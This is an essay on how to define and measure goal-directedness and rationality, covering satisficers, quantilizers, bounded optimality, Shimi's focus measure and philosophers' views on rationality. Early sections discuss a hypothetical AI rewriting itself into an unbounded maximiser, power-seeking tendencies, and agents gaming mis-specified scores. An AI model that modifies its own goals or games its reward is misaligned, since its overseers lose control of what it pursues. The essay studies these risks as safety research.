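Some researchers hoped that AI systems would be safer if they satisficed, since a system that aims only for a modest result has less reason to do anything extreme. Stuart Armstrong challenged this hope in a 2011 LessWrong post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His example is a machine that makes paperclips and whose goal is met once the expected number reaches 9, for instance once it is 90 percent sure that it has made ten.

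1. The satisficer accepts any action that brings the expected number of paperclips to at least 9.
2. It can rewrite its own program.
3. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected number of paperclips, and a satisficer sometimes takes another. The expected number is therefore at least as high with a maximiser in charge.
4. So if the satisficer has a plan that would reach 9, it could also reach 9 by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the plan to the maximiser.
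5. The plan may be complicated and the rewriting simple, in which case rewriting is the easier way to reach 9.

Armstrong concluded that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless we carefully program them not to do this.

A maximiser is sure to do at least as well as a satisficer only if it faces the same circumstances and is equally competent. Armstrong himself makes an exception for cases in which other agents punish maximisers. One commenter suggested that a satisficer might do better by making modest demands, because an attempt to take over the world would provoke resistance. A badly built maximiser could also do worse. If Ruth handed her bicycle to a dealer who held out for 0.98, hoping to get the most for it, she would end up with less than if she had settled for 0.6.

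Even if the claim is true, it follows only that becoming a maximiser would be acceptable to the satisficer, not that the satisficer would prefer it. A satisficer that already expects to reach 9 gains nothing by rewriting itself. If several other plans would also reach 9, the argument gives it no reason to choose this one unless it favours easy plans. Armstrong's title is therefore too strong, though it is still worrying that the satisficer has no objection to becoming a maximiser.

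A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has a positive reason to become a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, is on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would accept the 9, so she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, below her target. She can reach her target only by becoming a maximiser, because she would then refuse the 9 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9.

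The example depends on Sally making each decision separately. Another commenter pointed out that a satisficer that chose a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the 9 without rewriting itself. Armstrong took this to mean that such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser, which is true only if no strategy but the best one reaches the target. If Sally's target were 8.5, for example, she could keep making decisions as she did before.

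The argument also depends on whether the limit applies to the expected number of paperclips or to the utility of the outcome. Armstrong's satisficer is content once the expected number reaches 9, so it would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is 10. A commenter found it more natural to cap utility at 9 paperclips, so that any more add nothing. This agent would think the gamble nearly worthless and much prefer a guaranteed 9. Its goal is a threshold, like Ruth's entry fee, and it has no reason to become an agent that wants unlimited paperclips. Armstrong replied that this agent is already a maximiser, with a bounded utility function. That is correct, but its goal is less demanding. It could still do harm, for instance by counting its paperclips obsessively to become ever more certain that it has enough.

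Armstrong's definition also doesn't determine which of several acceptable actions the satisficer takes. Simon had noticed this gap in his own model. If the environment presents options in a fixed order, that order determines which satisfactory option comes first, but he had no theory of the order in which a chess player thinks of moves. The gap matters little for a bicycle seller, but a very capable machine might have both harmless and catastrophic ways of making nine paperclips, and the definition doesn't favour the harmless ones.

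### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, a design that specifies how to choose among the good options. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a formal version of satisficing. A quantilizer needs a utility function and a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving, such as a person's. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution and picks from it at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth of what a person might do.

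*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes q as a setting between imitation and optimisation. If q is 1, the agent copies the base distribution and ignores its utility function. As q approaches 0, the agent chooses the best action in the base distribution.

The quantilizer discards some actions and multiplies the probabilities of the rest by 1/q, so no action can be more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. If actions do hidden harm, and the amount is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

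Suppose a trading program has a base distribution of human trades, with expected profits spread evenly from 0 to 1. One trade in a thousand would crash the market, at a cost of 1,000 that the program's utility function leaves out. In the worst case, this trade is also the most profitable.

| Agent | Average profit | Chance of a crash | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 0.50 | 0.1% | 1 |
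| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 0.95 | 1% | 10 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 0.995 | 10% | 100 |
| Maximiser | 1 | 100% | 1,000 |

Most of the profit comes from the first step away from imitation. When q falls from 0.1 to 0.01, profit rises by less than 5 percent, but the expected hidden cost grows tenfold.

The design also answers part of Armstrong's argument, because becoming a maximiser isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize, even if it may be a good way to reach a target. If people almost never respond to a task by building a maximiser, a quantilizer that uses their behaviour as its base distribution will rarely do so either. The answer depends heavily on that choice of distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends earlier results about maximisers to other kinds of agent, including quantilizers, and finds that for most goals these agents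 tend to choose options that keep more outcomes open. The quantilizers it analyses use a uniform base distribution, in which bizarre actions are as likely as ordinary ones.

Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly when they make many decisions. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes ten choices in a row, a harmful sequence of actions can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* adapts quantilization to choosing a whole policy for a series of decisions.

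Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks whose scores were poor guides to what the designer wanted. In one, the designer wanted a hopping robot to stay up and move forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than the maximisers at what the designer wanted. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks, driving a car up a hill and playing pinball. Only pinball met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee, so the theory did not predict where quantilizers would do best.

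### Less demanding goals and weaker pursuit

A quantilizer with a large q is less directed towards its goal than a maximiser, since the goal has less influence on what it does. If we reversed their utility functions, the maximiser would go from the best action to the worst, while a quantilizer with q = 0.9 would mostly act as before. A quantilizer may still look purposeful if it copies purposeful people. A program with q = 1 that imitates chess players will make moves that tend to win, even if its own utility function ranks losing highest. Its moves are directed towards winning because the players wanted to win.

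Someone who knowingly takes £65 instead of £90 is harder to classify. She may be as determined as anyone to reach her threshold of £60, but above it, her belief that £90 is better has no effect on her choice. If her goal is to get the most money, she pursues it weakly above that threshold. An observer could reasonably conclude instead that she only wanted £60. That goal is less demanding, and she may pursue it wholeheartedly, but success at an easy goal is only weak evidence that she had it. A person who stops searching to save time, effort or money differs from both of these cases, because she wants the best result after taking into account what the search uses up.

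Simon's rule may lead Ruth to stop searching too soon, but that alone doesn't make her less directed towards her goal. The rule may be the best method she has, given what she knows. We could test whether she wanted to win the chess game or only to make a decent move by showing her two safe moves at once, one of which also wins her opponent's queen. If she understands both and takes the queen, her low standard was a way of limiting her search. If she would be equally happy to play the other move, she probably wasn't trying to win.

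## Judging an agent against its own limits

If Ruth's rule is the best one for someone with her knowledge and ability to calculate, it seems fairer to compare her play with what she could have managed than with perfect play. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) similarly suggests that we may need to judge an AI agent's decision by the information, time and resources the agent had when deciding. To do this exactly, we have to say what else the agent could have done.

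### The best program for a machine

Russell and Subramanian argued in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that perfect rationality is the wrong ideal for artificial intelligence because no real system can meet it. A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, but finding that action takes time. A chess program that searches every line of play to the end of the game will eventually find the right move, but the search may take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the program's clock will run out before it finishes.

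Russell and Subramanian compare whole programs, since a program is what a designer controls. An agent could instead calculate, before each move, exactly how much thinking that move deserves. But this calculation also takes time, and they point out that it is often harder than choosing the move.

Let M be a machine, L(M) the set of all programs it can run, and E the environments it may face, each with its own probability. V(l, M, E) is the average utility that M achieves in those environments when it runs the program l. A program l_opt is bounded-optimal if

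l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), where l ranges over L(M),

which means that no other program for M does better on average. Some program always meets this standard. A personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits, can hold 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. Most of them don't play legal chess, but at least one must have the best expected score under tournament conditions. Nobody knows which.

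Russell and Subramanian could find the best program for much simpler agents, such as a machine that sorts letters. In one of their examples, an agent has three procedures for choosing an action. The first takes 2 seconds and its choice is worth 0.2 on average, the second takes 5 seconds and is worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and is worth 0.7. If the agent must act within 6 seconds and a late action is worth nothing, the best program runs the second procedure. On a machine twice as fast, that program is no longer the best, because the third procedure finishes in 3.5 seconds.

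If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the second procedure is still the best single choice on the original machine. It meets the deadline half the time, for an average score of 0.25, against 0.21 for the third and 0.16 for the first. Running all three in order also averages 0.25, because the quick procedure gives the agent a result to fall back on but delays the second by 2 seconds.

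The definition leaves open whether the agent has the goal. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as an external description of the designer's problem, and the program need not represent it. Imagine a machine so small that it can run only two chess programs, one that always plays the first legal move in alphabetical order and one that always plays the last. Whichever loses less often is bounded-optimal for winning, but neither is trying to win. Ruth may want very much to win, even though she almost certainly isn't using the best method her brain could run.

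### Human shortcuts

People don't come with a list of the programs they could run, but psychologists can make assumptions about what the mind is able to do. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, use bounded optimality in this way to explain how people think. The best mental shortcut, or heuristic, for a given situation is the one with the highest value of

E[u(result)] − E[cost],

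where E stands for an average, u(result) is the utility of the judgement or decision it leads to, and the cost is the time and mental effort it uses up. They don't think that people calculate this. In their view evolution, learning and childhood development have already found good heuristics for most of our decisions.

In a resource-rational analysis, the researcher first states the problem that some part of the mind has to solve. The researcher then assumes a set of basic mental operations and how much of the mind's limited resources each one uses, derives the procedure that makes the best use of these operations, and compares its predictions with what people do. If the two differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again, or stops if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

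Lieder and Griffiths apply this to anchoring, the tendency of people's numerical estimates to stay too close to their first guess. Psychologists have usually taken anchoring as a sign that people think too little. But suppose Ruth is guessing how many sweets are in a jar that holds 100, and her first guess is 60. Each further round of thought halves her error, and costs her as much as being wrong by three sweets. (The figures are invented.)

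| Rounds of thought | Estimate | Error | Cost of thinking | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| 4 | 97.5 | 2.5 | 12 | 14.5 |

She does best to stop after three rounds, with an estimate of 95. If her first guess had been 140, she would have stopped at 105. Her answer therefore depends on where she started, which is the bias psychologists observe, even though she couldn't have used her effort better. If mistakes were four times as bad for her, she should think for five rounds, and her error would shrink to about one sweet.

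Lieder and Griffiths describe a more complicated model, in which the mind proposes random adjustments to an estimate and accepts or rejects each one. If this process went on long enough, it would lead to the best possible estimate. They report that many anchoring effects are consistent with people making the best number of adjustments, but this doesn't show that people stop adjusting because that number is best.

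They also suggest that limits may help explain why people have goals. An agent with unlimited computing power could score every possible outcome of every action and choose the best action. People can't do this, so they choose something to aim at and plan backwards from it, ignoring nearly everything else that might happen. If this is right, having a goal is one way of coping with limited ability, and we should hesitate to treat limited ability as evidence that an agent has no goals.

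### Which limits count

We can always make an agent look better by adding to its limits. Suppose we count as limits Ruth's skill, her tiredness and her habit of playing the bad move C one time in ten. If we keep adding until we have included everything that affects her choices, nobody with the same limits could play better, because anybody with the same limits would play exactly as she does. In Russell and Subramanian's formula, this amounts to shrinking L(M) until it contains only the agent's own program. That program is then the best in the set by any utility function, including one that rewards losing, so every agent would be optimal at everything.

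The chess position from earlier shows how this happens gradually. Ruth averages −0.23 there. Suppose that with a radio playing, the best she can do is play B seven times in ten, A twice and C once.

| What we hold fixed | Best average still possible | Ruth's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| The position | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| The position and her skill | −0.12 | 0.11 |
| The position, her skill and the radio | −0.21 | 0.02 |
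| Everything that affects her choices | −0.23 | 0 |

Russell and Subramanian can reply that their definition holds the machine fixed and lets the program vary. They compare a chess program with every other program that would fit in the same memory, so its bad design doesn't excuse its bad play. This works well for a personal computer but is harder to apply to a person, whose brain changes as she learns. Ruth's ignorance of chess openings could count as a limit of the machine or a flaw in the program. A neural network raises the same difficulty, because its trained weights could count as part of either.

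Lieder and Griffiths use evidence about the mind to decide what counts as a limit. Their limits are a small set of basic operations, the time each one takes, and the capacity of working memory, which researchers can estimate from other tasks. They hold these limits fixed while deriving the best procedure, but accept that a large change, such as exhaustion, may require redoing the analysis.

Their method carries a risk of the same kind. If researchers may revise the assumed limits whenever people do worse than predicted, they could keep tightening them until people look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths partly guard against this by allowing an analysis to end with people still well short of the prediction, as long as the researchers have made a reasonable attempt to model the limits from the available evidence. People fell short in one set of planning experiments, where they achieved about 86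 percent of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent, and agreed with the best strategy about 55 percent of the time. In simple visual judgements, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, people tend to gather more evidence than the best trade-off requires.

Another check is to change the stakes. Suppose that on each turn one of two buttons pays out, the left one 70 percent of the time and the right one 30 percent. People tend to press the left button on about 70 percent of turns, which wins 58 percent of the time, although pressing it every time would win 70 percent. Lieder and Griffiths cite a model in which this is sensible, because imagining a single outcome and acting on it saves time for other decisions. They also cite experiments in which people moved gradually towards always choosing the better option as the money on offer increased. So these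 people were able to win more than 58 percent of the time, even though they didn't when the stakes were low.

Where we should draw the line also depends on what we want to know. A coach deciding whether lessons would help Ruth shouldn't treat her ignorance as fixed. A friend wondering whether she was trying last night should treat it as fixed, because she couldn't have learned the openings by the evening however hard she tried. If the question is whether she has the goal, it seems best to count as limits only what she couldn't have overcome by caring more about winning. The radio is then not a limit if she would have turned it off for an important game. The score for language models that compares competence with capability draws the line roughly here.

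### Focus

Bounded optimality compares an agent with the best program available to it. In *Focus*, Shimi instead compares it with every policy that training for the goal could produce, including the bad ones. The training is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to favour those that lead to reward. The measure has four steps.

1. Describe the goal as a set of states, and give a reward of 1 in those states and 0 in all others.
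2. Collect every policy that reinforcement learning can produce from this reward, including those it passes through on the way to a good one.
3. Measure the distance from the agent's policy to that collection. If the policies always choose the same action in the same state, the distance can be the share of states in which they differ.
4. The smaller the distance, the greater the agent's focus on the goal.

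All the later versions of AlphaGo Zero from its training would be in the collection for winning at Go, so they would all have the highest possible focus, even though most lose to their successors. A player who had never trained but chose the same move as one of these versions in 95 percent of positions would be at a distance of at most 0.05 from the collection. Neither score depends on who wins, as Shimi wanted.

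The word "every" causes a problem because training has to start from some policy. If it can start from any policy and stop immediately, every policy is in the collection, and a program that resigns on its first turn has maximal focus on winning. Shimi saw this and suggested requiring a minimum amount of training, such as enough to update the estimated value of every state at least once.

A commenter showed that this minimum could be too strict or too lenient. It would be too strict if a Go program had to visit every position, because the program would become extremely strong and the collection would no longer include the weak players it was meant for. It could be too lenient for a program that estimates values with a neural network, because training can change the program's estimates for positions it has never visited, so it might update every value with very little training. Shimi replied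 that he was no longer convinced by his condition and had no decent alternative.

The choice of training method causes a similar problem. Another commenter pointed out that one could write a learning algorithm that outputs any policy we choose when the goal is G and learns normally otherwise. If we allow all algorithms, the collection for G therefore includes every policy. If we allow only a simple algorithm that stores a separate value for each state, it learns nothing about one state from another, so the collection may leave out agents that can apply what they learned to new situations. Shimi conceded in the comments to *Focus* that reinforcement learning might not be the right basis for the measure. He still thought focus could be measured separately from competence, but said he didn't yet know how.

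#### Wide goals and neighbouring goals

Even with a perfect collection of policies, it would be hard to tell goals apart with this measure. Shimi accepts that if one goal includes all the states of another and some more, an agent's focus on the wider goal is always at least as great as its focus on the narrower one. In the extreme case, every policy achieves the goal of being in any state at all, so every agent is maximally focused on that goal. It was similarly hard to tell whether Ruth wants as much money as possible for her bicycle or just at least £60, since £90 satisfies both goals.

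Shimi's answer is to give wide goals less weight, so that modest focus on a narrow goal counts for more than great focus on a trivial one. He doesn't say how much less weight they should get. The number of states in a goal also depends on how finely we divide up the world, and it would be odd if an agent became less goal-directed because we described its surroundings in more detail.

A commenter tried a different remedy. A system that fetches bananas is maximally focused on the goal "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess", which seems wrong. The commenter suggested defining the goal across many environments and scoring the agent by the one in which it does worst. One environment might be a room with no bananas and a chessboard on which one move gives checkmate, which only an agent with the wider goal would play. Shimi liked the idea but replied that a wider goal would still never score lower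 than a narrower one, and he seems to be right. The remedy is still an improvement, because the banana-fetcher no longer has maximal focus on a goal it would ignore when there were no bananas.

Goals that lie close together are harder still. A commenter imagined a chain of N states in which an agent can either step forward or go back to the start. One agent has learned to reach the fifth state, and another the sixth. Both step forward through the first four states. In the fifth, the first agent has its reward and goes back to the start to collect it again, while the second steps forward. Both go back from the sixth state and any later one. Their policies therefore differ in one state out of N, a distance of 0.1 if the chain has 10 states and 0.001 if it has 1,000.

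By this measure, then, the first agent is almost perfectly focused on the sixth state, although it turns round just before reaching it every time. We could describe it as aiming for the sixth state and making a single mistake, or as aiming for the fifth and making none, and the distances hardly differ. Shimi replied that perhaps we can't distinguish the two goals by behaviour. But the two agents do behave differently, since only one of them ever enters the sixth state. This difference barely affects the measure because every state counts equally, including hundreds that neither agent visits. If we weighted each state by how often the first agent is in it, the distance would be 0.2 however long the chain was. The weighting would help less if the two possible goals were the 500th and 501st states, where the distance would be only 0.002.

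We might do better to change the chain. If we blocked the way back from the fifth state, the second agent would go forward as before, while the first would have to choose between staying and going on. This would require agents that can respond to the change, which an agent that follows a fixed list of actions for each state can't do.

#### What should rise with goal-directedness

Shimi and his collaborators then reviewed the literature on goal-directedness and, in January 2021, published five tests for any definition of it. The first is that goals must be a narrower class than utility functions, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Three others are that, as goal-directedness increases, an explanation in terms of goals should predict the system better than a mechanical explanation does, the system should adapt better to new circumstances, and it should take account of a longer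 future. They found this interest in the long term mainly in writing about the risks of AI.

The review divides the remaining test, competence, into two parts. The first is how far a system can get towards its goal, such as the range of opponents it can beat. The second is efficiency, or how directly it gets there. A goal-directed system needs only a minimum of the first, because we couldn't identify its goal from its behaviour if it were hopeless at pursuing it. Some definitions don't require even that minimum, because they identify goals by looking inside the system. The more goal-directed a system is, the more efficient it should be.

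The first half of this test fits what Shimi said about weak players. The second half is right only if we measure efficiency against what the agent knows. Ruth may need sixty moves to win an endgame that a master would win in twenty, because nobody has taught her the technique. If she knew the quick way and took the slow one, we would have more reason to doubt that she cared about winning. The review notes that quantilizers might count against the link between goal-directedness and efficiency, since they give up some efficiency by design and may still reach their goals. But a quantilizer is less directed towards its goal than a maximiser, so it may not be an exception.

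### What an unreliable agent must know

An agent that often fails may still have to know much about its surroundings. *General agents contain world models* proves this for agents that can take on many different goals. For example, an agent with a failure rate δ of 0.9 need only reach a goal one time in twenty if the best possible agent would reach it half the time.

The theorem also depends on the depth of the goals, n, which is the greatest number of subgoals the agent may have to reach in order. A robot that has to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger has a goal of depth 3. The agent must keep within its failure rate for every goal up to depth n. We can then work out, from its choices alone, an estimate of the probability that any given action in any given state leads to any other state. If the true probability is P, the estimate is wrong by at most

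√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A set of such probabilities is a predictive model of the environment, since it is enough to simulate what would happen after any series of actions. The table gives the greatest possible error when P is 0.5. A dash means the bound is above 0.5, which is uninformative because no estimate of a probability of 0.5 can be off by more than 0.5.

| Failure rate | n = 11 | n = 101 | n = 1,001 | n = 10,001 |
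|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | – | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | – | – | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Under this guarantee, an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 that handles goals of depth 1,001 must therefore encode as accurate a model as a perfect agent that handles goals of depth 101. An agent with any failure rate below 1 must encode an accurate model if the goals it handles are deep enough.

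In the proof, the agent chooses between two tasks. Imagine a robot and a sticky door that opens on 30 percent of pushes. In either task, the robot must push the door 100 times, returning to it after each attempt. It succeeds at the first task if the door opens more than r times, and at the second if the door opens r times or fewer. It must choose a task at the start. The robot is almost certain to succeed at the first task when r is 10, and at the second when r is 50. As r increases, a perfect robot switches from the first task to the second when r reaches 30, so its choices reveal how often the door opens.

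A robot with a failure rate of 0.9 can sometimes choose the worse task, but only if its chance of success at that task is at least a tenth of its chance at the better one. For this door, that is possible only when r is between 24 and 35. Below 24 the robot has to choose the first task, and above 35 the second. We can still infer from its choices that the door opens on between about 24 and 36 percent of pushes, and a robot that knew nothing about the door could not reliably make those choices.

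The argument requires deep goals. An agent that only ever has to reach the right state on its next step can be perfect without such a model, because it needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not whether that action works 90 percent of the time or 20 percent.

*General agents contain world models* also describes an experiment with agents that did not meet the theorem's assumption. The researchers trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth the researchers tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. Because the agents did fairly well on average, the researchers could still recover the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

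The theorem applies to environments that the agent can observe completely. It shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also takes the agent's goals as given. We tell the robot which tasks to attempt and see how it chooses, so the result concerns what an agent must know to pursue goals with some success, not whether it has a goal of its own. If an agent never succeeds at anything, its failure rate is 1 and the bound is infinite. Such an agent may know nothing, or it may understand its surroundings well but plan very badly, in which case this method could miss what it knows.

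We can vary the requirement for agents that fail because they are mistaken. We assume that the agent has its own model of the environment and require it to choose fairly well according to that model, rather than to do fairly well in the real environment. The same method then recovers the agent's model, including its errors. If Ruth believes that pawns capture straight ahead, plans that rely on this belief may fail, but they could still be sensible for the game she thinks she is playing.

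## How much rationality having a goal requires

If Ruth's plans make sense for the game she thinks she is playing, it is easy to accept that she wants to win, however badly they turn out. Other players choose moves that are poor even by the standards of what they themselves know and believe. One argument concludes that an agent who does badly enough has no goals at all:

1. To say that an agent has a goal is to expect it to do what it believes will further that goal.
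2. Such expectations come true only if the agent is largely rational.
3. An agent that usually fails is not largely rational.
4. So an agent that usually fails has no goals.

The weak point is the claim that frequent failure shows a lack of rationality. The link between goals and rationality has well-known defenders.

### Prediction and charity

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. Someone who knows the program can take the design stance and follow its instructions to find the move. Someone who knows the state of every circuit can take the physical stance and apply the laws of physics. The best chess computers of the time were too complicated for either method to be practical, even for their designers, so an opponent would do better to take the intentional stance and work out the best move for a player with the machine's information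 and the goal of winning.

Predicting a machine's moves from its goals works only if the machine tends to find good moves. Dennett gives the example of a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. We expect it to head for the cheese, because we assume that it wants to eat and to avoid the cat. But if a mouse with these desires might see the cat and walk up to it anyway, knowing what it wants doesn't help us predict where it will go. Dennett concludes that attributing beliefs to an animal gives us no predictive power unless we also assume that it believes what follows from them.

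Dennett calls something an intentional system if we can predict its behaviour by treating it as rational and attributing beliefs and desires to it. He doesn't require it to have beliefs and desires in any further sense. If this is all that having a goal requires, an agent too irrational to predict in this way has no goal. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is a formal version of the idea. It measures how much better we can predict an agent's choices by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random.

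Someone could object that an unpredictable agent might have goals that nobody can detect. The philosopher Donald Davidson linked goals to rationality for a different reason. He held that we can make sense of people only by following a principle of charity, interpreting them so that their beliefs come out mostly true and consistent. Suppose a visiting chess player who speaks no English says "Turm" whenever she moves a rook. We can infer that the word means "rook" only if we assume that she is usually right about what is in front of her, because otherwise it could mean anything.

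If Ruth moves her queen to a square where a pawn can take it, she may want to win and have missed the pawn, or she may have seen it and want to lose. If we can attribute any beliefs we like to her, any move is consistent with any goal. To narrow down what she wants, we have to assume that she notices most of what she looks at and acts sensibly on what she notices.

In *Minimal Rationality*, Cherniak (1981) quotes Davidson as saying that we are committed to finding "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in the people we interpret. Davidson sometimes seems to ask for more. He doubted that anyone could say clearly what would convince us that a man preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a at once. Cherniak replies that people often speak and act in ways best explained by such inconsistent preferences.

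### Failing without being irrational

Dennett's assumption is about how an agent chooses given its information, and that information may be wrong. An opponent who knows what Ruth wrongly believes about pawns can use the intentional stance to predict her blunders. An agent with accurate information may also fail. A doctor who treats only patients with an almost incurable disease may lose nearly all of them while making every decision well.

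An agent can also succeed by reasoning badly. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011, first published in the early 1980s), the philosopher Stephen Stich imagines an animal that falls ill after eating one food and from then on treats everything similar as poisonous. Most of its new beliefs are false, but if there is plenty of other food, they do it little harm and may save its life.

Stich used this example against Dennett's suggestion that we can rely on evolution to make creatures rational. Dennett had argued that if we found creatures on a distant planet and knew that natural selection had shaped them, we could assume that their design suited their needs and start attributing beliefs and desires to them. Stich objected that natural selection favours beliefs that are useful, whether or not they are true, and may favour a method of reasoning that is invalid but usually gives the right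 answer.

The argument's third step is therefore false, but we could repair it by making it about choices that make no sense given the agent's own beliefs, rather than about failure. Suppose Ruth knows how bishops move, sees her opponent's bishop, and puts her queen in its path for no reason. Neither a false belief about the rules nor a strong opponent explains her move. If she moved like this on every turn, Dennett and Davidson would apparently have to say that she wasn't trying to win.

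### The boy at the lemonade stand

Stich thinks we are much more tolerant of bad reasoning than Dennett suggests. Dennett had written that when our predictions about people fail, we look for gaps in their information or for different goals before we question their rationality. Stich thinks this is wrong about familiar mistakes. When a neighbour's boy gives him the wrong change at a lemonade stand, Stich supposes that the boy can't yet do sums very well in his head, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to keep two cents for himself.

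Psychologists attribute goals to people who reason badly. In a puzzle by Peter Wason, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards, when turned over, could disprove the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, but many people choose E and 4. The 4 cannot disprove the rule, because the rule allows any letter behind it. Nobody concludes that these people wanted to get the puzzle wrong. Stich argues in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* that if only ideally rational agents had beliefs, we could not coherently describe the results of such experiments.

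Stich raises a similar problem about desires. Dennett proposed, as a rough principle, that a system has the desires it ought to have, given its biological needs and the best practicable means of meeting them. Stich imagines a man called Brown who collects spiders, though they are worth nothing and he doesn't find them pretty. Brown dislikes hot weather, but he spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a species he lacks. He obviously wants this spider, but it would be strange to say that he ought to. A goal may be pointless by most people's standards even though the person pursues it sensibly.

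Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, replied by adding details to the lemonade example. The lemonade costs 12 cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy hands back 11 cents instead of 13. If the customer points out the mistake, we expect the boy to be surprised and embarrassed and to hand over two more cents. We expect surprise because we think he believed the change was right, and we expect him to hand over the money because we think he wants to be honest. These predictions treat him as rational. But it is hard to say what he believed about the sum while he was counting out the coins, since he may know that 25 minus 12 is 13. Dennett held that beliefs and desires don't explain the slip itself, and that to explain it we have to take the design stance and ask how the boy does arithmetic.

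In the same paper, Dennett denied that being rational means believing everything that follows from one's beliefs. He now used "rational" as a general term of approval for ways of thinking, without tying it to a particular theory. This makes his position more plausible, but less clear about how irrational an agent could be before he would say it had no beliefs or desires.

Dennett may be right that we can't explain the slip by citing the boy's beliefs, but his reply still grants Stich that the boy wanted to give the right change throughout. We need to know this to predict how he will react to his mistake. Likewise, if Ruth gasps when the bishop takes her queen and asks to take the move back, we have good reason to think she was trying to win, even if no belief of hers explains why she put the queen there.

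On Stich's own account, we judge other people's reasoning against ours, not against an ideal. He compares two workers at a factory. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to stop a dangerous operation. His data logically implied that it was dangerous, but nobody could have seen this until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. Otto has memorised an instruction to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. He sees the light and remembers the instruction but does nothing, and says that evacuating never occurred to him. We can easily imagine making Oscar's mistake, but we start to suspect that Otto was asleep, hadn't learned the instruction or had a sinister motive.

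This seems right about how people judge each other, but it is less convincing as an account of who has goals. Suppose a creature proved hard theorems easily but constantly forgot what it had seen a second earlier. We might find its mistakes as baffling as Otto's, and it might be just as baffled by ours. Stich accepts that we can't comfortably describe the beliefs of such minds. But that difficulty could come from our own limits in describing them, and it doesn't by itself show that the creature isn't trying to do anything.

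### Some, but not all

Cherniak looked for a standard of rationality that is lower than perfection and doesn't depend on how much the agent resembles the person judging it. He calls an action apparently appropriate if, according to the agent's beliefs, it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires. His minimal condition is that an agent with a given set of beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the apparently appropriate actions.

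He reaches this condition by ruling out the alternatives. If an agent didn't have to attempt any of these actions, attributing beliefs and desires to it wouldn't help us predict what it will do. If it had to attempt all of them, no human being would qualify, because people are forgetful and careless and have limited time to think. But we do successfully predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires, so the standard we use must lie somewhere in between.

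Acting appropriately also requires drawing conclusions. Cherniak describes a person who supposedly believes that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains. He also believes that he is standing below the dam and would drown if it broke, and he doesn't want to die. If he never draws even easy, useful conclusions, such as that the dam will break, he has no reason to run, and it becomes doubtful that he has these beliefs. An agent also has to choose which conclusions to look for. Someone who starts from a belief p and deduces only "p and p", then "p and p and p", reasons correctly but learns nothing useful.

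But no agent can draw every useful conclusion from its beliefs. Cherniak's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Many mathematicians had spent their lives wanting to know whether it followed from axioms they accepted, and when Cherniak wrote in 1981, nobody had found out. It would be absurd to conclude that they didn't believe the axioms.

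Even avoiding contradictions can be too much to require of an agent. The consistency of a set of beliefs can be checked with a truth table, which has a row for each way the basic propositions could be true or false. The beliefs are consistent if they are all true in at least one row. The table has four rows for two propositions, eight for three, and 2ⁿ for n.

Cherniak's *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988) imagines an ideal computer that checks each row of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton, or about 3 × 10²³ rows a second. The accompanying table shows how long the computer would need.

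| Independent propositions | Rows | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4 billionths of a second |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7 weeks |
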